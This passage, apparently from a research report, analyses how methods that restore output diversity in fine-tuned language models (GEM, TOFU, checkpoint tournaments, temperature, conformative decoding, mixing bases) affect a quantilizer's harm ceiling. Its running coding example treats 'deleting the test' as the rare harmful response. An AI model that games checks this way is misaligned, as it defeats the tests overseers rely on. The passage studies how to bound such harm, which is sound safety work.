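Li and colleagues used GEM with β = 0.7 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on a general instruction dataset. The entropy of its outputs was 0.76, against 0.42 after cross-entropy training. Weight decay and random input noise, two common defences against overfitting, left entropy almost unchanged. On the HumanEval coding problems, single-draw accuracy was nearly the same with GEM as with cross-entropy (32.6% against 32.7%), but pass@100 rose from 75.5% to 82.5%. In chat, the best of 32 responses by a reward model's score beat GPT-4's answer 3.1 percentage points more often with GEM. GEM needed about half as many draws to match cross-entropy's performance. If that carries over to a quantilizer, the designer could double q, which would lower the harm ceiling as long as GEM less than doubled the base model's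 harm rate.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's method, TOFU, extends GEM with a weight that makes the model learn more from tokens it predicts poorly, so that it does not neglect rare patterns in the training data. They fine-tuned three mathematics models on 100,000 worked solutions and measured coverage, the chance that at least one of several samples is correct. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the Minerva science questions and the GSM8K word problems.

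| Loss | Minerva, coverage | Minerva, single draw | GSM8K, coverage | GSM8K, single draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.9% | 15.1% | 81.7% | 60.1% |
| GEM | 34.9% | 15.1% | 76.2% | 61.5% |
| TOFU | 38.6% | 14.7% | 88.0% | 46.8% |

TOFU gave better coverage than cross-entropy for all three models on all three benchmarks. GEM also gave better coverage than cross-entropy on Minerva, but it gave lower coverage on GSM8K for every model, so a loss that preserves entropy does not always preserve the answers a quantilizer needs.

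The same study fine-tuned six general models on Alpaca, a dataset of varied instructions, and asked them to write stories and follow short prompts. GEM and TOFU recovered much of the variety that cross-entropy removed, with a small drop in quality as rated by a judge model. Another loss, λ-PR, gave by far the most varied outputs, but the judge rated them below the pretrained model's in 11 of 12 comparisons, so that variety adds little probability mass on good outputs.

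### Stopping earlier and choosing by coverage

Pass@N at large N fell over the epochs of SFT on MATH, so a designer can save a checkpoint after each epoch and use an early one to keep more coverage. This requires no extra training. However, harmfulness generally peaked in the first epoch or two in the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, so the epoch with the best coverage may also have the worst harm rate.

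Developers usually choose among checkpoints by validation loss, the average cross-entropy on held-out examples. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament instead. For each pair of checkpoints, it counts the share of held-out responses to which one gives at least N times the probability that the other does. Each checkpoint's score is its worst result against any rival, and the lowest score wins. Write π for a candidate and π′ for a rival. The winner is

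$$\arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_N(\pi'\,\|\,\pi),$$

where Ĉov_N(π′‖π) is the share of responses to which π′ gives at least N times π's probability. Although nobody can compute the coverage profile against human text, the tournament needs only the checkpoints' own probabilities for that text.

Suppose a late checkpoint gives 90 of 100 held-out responses a probability of 0.5 each and the other ten 0.0001 each, while an early checkpoint gives all 100 a probability of 0.1. The late checkpoint has the lower validation loss, 1.5 nats against 2.3. In a tournament with N = 100, the late checkpoint scores 10%, because the early one gives ten of the responses 1,000 times as much probability. The early checkpoint scores zero, because the late one never gives a response more than five times as much. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and a reliable score would return the held-out response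 every time with the early checkpoint as its base, and about 90% of the time with the late one.

The guarantee is looser than the example suggests. In a tournament with N = 100, the winner's coverage profile at level 1,000 is, up to a constant factor, at most the best candidate's profile at level 10, plus 0.1, plus a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows. A version that also samples responses from the candidates removes the 0.1 but needs one candidate to be close to the data distribution everywhere. In the graph-reasoning experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints with better pass@N than those with the lowest KL divergence. But the tournament can detect a lost response only if some rival still covers it, so a designer should enter the pretrained model as a rival.

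The tournament also detects almost no new harm. If the early checkpoint moved half its probability to harmful responses, its probability for every held-out response would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The late checkpoint would then give each of 90 responses ten times as much probability, still far below the threshold of 100, so the harmful early checkpoint would win. A designer can guard against this by first discarding checkpoints whose sampled harm rate is too high.

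### Changing how the model samples

Raising the temperature flattens the base without any training. If we treat each response in the coding example as a single choice and sample the narrowed base at temperature 2, its good mass rises from 0.8% to 9.4% and its harm rate from 0.2% to 3.3%. The good mass grows about 12-fold and the harm about 17-fold, so the change fails the break-even test. Harm grows faster because the harmful response, deleting the test, was the least likely one, and a higher temperature raises the probability of rare responses by the largest factor. The change would pass if the harmful response had been more common than the good ones.

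In a real model, temperature acts on every token, so the errors added by raising it accumulate. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1% per step, the chance that a 300-token answer contains none falls from 74% to 5%. This may be one reason raising the temperature did not restore the lost pass@k in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.

Truncating less, for example by raising p in top-p sampling, can bring back answers that had a probability of exactly zero. In the earlier example, fine-tuning pushed the only token that led to a good solution out of the top-p set, and sampling without truncation would restore its 2% probability. It would also bring back any harmful response that needed a discarded token, so a harm rate measured under truncation does not apply to untruncated sampling.

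Peeperkorn and colleagues developed conformative decoding, which uses the pretrained model to guide the tuned one. At each step, it applies top-p filtering to the tuned model's distribution, then takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities for the remaining tokens and rescales the result. With equal weights, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities.

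Suppose the tuned model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the pretrained model gives them 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the tuned model's first two tokens. Conformative decoding then raises the second from 5% to 13%, but the third stays at zero. If the good solution needs the third token, conformative decoding does not help at any q. Averaging the two models before truncation would give the third token about 5%. In early trials, Peeperkorn and colleagues found that this order gave more variety but often poor text.

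The researchers tested the method on the same story prompts and five tuned models as before. Diversity within each prompt rose for four of the models but not for Llama 3.1 8B, whose variety of wording fell. Recall of the human stories rose for all five, and precision held steady or improved slightly. They describe the gains as significant but modest. The method requires running two models at once.

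Averaging two models' log-probabilities can make a harmful response more likely than it is under either model. Suppose the tuned model gives 80% to token A, 10% to token B and 10% to a harmful token, and the pretrained model gives 10% to A, 80% to B and 10% to the harmful token. The combined distribution gives the harmful token 15%, because its probability is the same under both models while those of A and B differ. The two models' harm rates alone therefore don't bound the harm rate of the combination.

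### Drawing from both bases

A simpler fix does allow such a bound. For each response, the designer draws from the broad base B with probability e and from the narrowed base S otherwise, then ranks all the draws together. The choice has to cover a whole response, since switching models at every token would produce a different distribution. The new base's good mass and harm rate are weighted averages of the two bases' values:

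$$g = e\,g_B + (1-e)\,g_S, \qquad h = e\,h_B + (1-e)\,h_S.$$

A designer who has measured both harm rates can calculate the mixture's harm rate without further testing. The mixture also gives every response at least e times its probability under the broad base, so at e = 0.1 no response is more than ten times rarer than under the broad base.

Dividing h by g gives

$$\frac{h}{g} = w\,\frac{h_B}{g_B} + (1-w)\,\frac{h_S}{g_S}, \qquad w = \frac{e\,g_B}{e\,g_B+(1-e)\,g_S}.$$

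Since w is between 0 and 1, the mixture's ratio of harm rate to good mass is between the ratios of the two bases. The worst-case ceiling on harm at a success rate s is s times this ratio, so on a single prompt no mixture has a lower ceiling than the better base when the designer can choose q freely. For the broad and mildly narrowed bases of the previous section, the ceilings at a success rate of 100% were 10% and 5%, and a mixture with e = 0.1 has a ceiling of 6.8%.

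If q is fixed, a mixture of the broad and mildly narrowed bases can beat either one alone. At q = 0.005, the broad base always succeeds, with a ceiling of 20%, while the mildly narrowed base succeeds 40% of the time, with a ceiling of 2%. A mixture with e = 0.375 always succeeds, with a ceiling of 8.75%. Mixing only makes up for a badly chosen q, since the mildly narrowed base at q = 0.002 does better than the mixture.

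Mixing is most useful when the better base changes from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, the broad base has g = 0.1 and h = 0.001 on every prompt. The narrowed base has h = 0.0001, with g = 0.9 on 70% of prompts and g = 0.001 on the other 30%. The table gives the upper bound on harm when q equals the good mass on each prompt, and the average number of draws needed to find a good answer.

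| Share from broad base (e) | Ceiling on the 70% | Ceiling on the 30% | Average ceiling | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (narrowed only) | 0.01% | 10% | 3.0% | 301 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 1.7% | 0.54% | 28 |
| 0.4 | 0.08% | 1.1% | 0.40% | 8.6 |
| 1 (broad only) | 1% | 1% | 1% | 10 |

On each kind of prompt, one of the two bases alone does better than any mixture. On average, the mixture with e = 0.4 has the lowest ceiling in the table and needs the fewest draws. A designer who could tell the two kinds of prompt apart would use the better base on each, which would lower the average ceiling to 0.31%.

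The designer can set q = g on each prompt without knowing g, by fixing a pass mark on the score and returning the first draw that reaches it. With a reliable score, this amounts to sampling from the good responses alone. If a single q has to succeed on every prompt, the mixture brings no gain here. With e = 0.4, it needs a q of about 0.04 and has a ceiling of 1.1%, slightly worse than the broad base at q = 0.1.

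The closest published test of pooling is in the theorem-proving experiments of Chen, Raventós and colleagues. They pooled 4,000 attempts from each of five models, one trained with cross-entropy and four with different values of N_eff. The pooled attempts proved 43.6% of the MiniF2F problems, while 20,000 attempts from the cross-entropy model alone proved 39.5%. On theorems from Lean's mathematics library, the figures were 62.2% and 57.0%. The best model differs from theorem to theorem, because the models trained for wide search are better at short proofs and those trained for narrow search are better at long ones. All five models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and nobody has reported the same test with a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version.

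### Which remedies have a harm test

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Harm test |
|---|---|---|
| DCO | Mathematics and theorem proving | None |
| GEM and TOFU | Chat, coding, writing, mathematics and general knowledge | Malicious requests |
| Earlier stopping | pass@N by epoch | Only in a separate study, without pass@N |
| Tournament | pass@N on a synthetic graph task | None |
| Higher temperature on a trained model | pass@k | None |
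| Conformative decoding | Diversity and quality of stories | None |
| Pooling several models | Theorem proving | None |

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the entropy-preserving losses for harm by sending two standard sets of malicious requests to the six general models after fine-tuning and counting how often each model answered instead of declining. Qwen-3 and Phi-4, which already had safety training, answered no more often after TOFU than after cross-entropy. The other four models already answered so many of the requests that the test could hardly have detected further harm.

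We can conclude little from this about harm in ordinary tasks. A remedy that restores rare good answers may also restore rare harmful ones, and a test of typical answers would probably miss the harmful ones, judging by the 10,000-sample measurements by Angell and colleagues.
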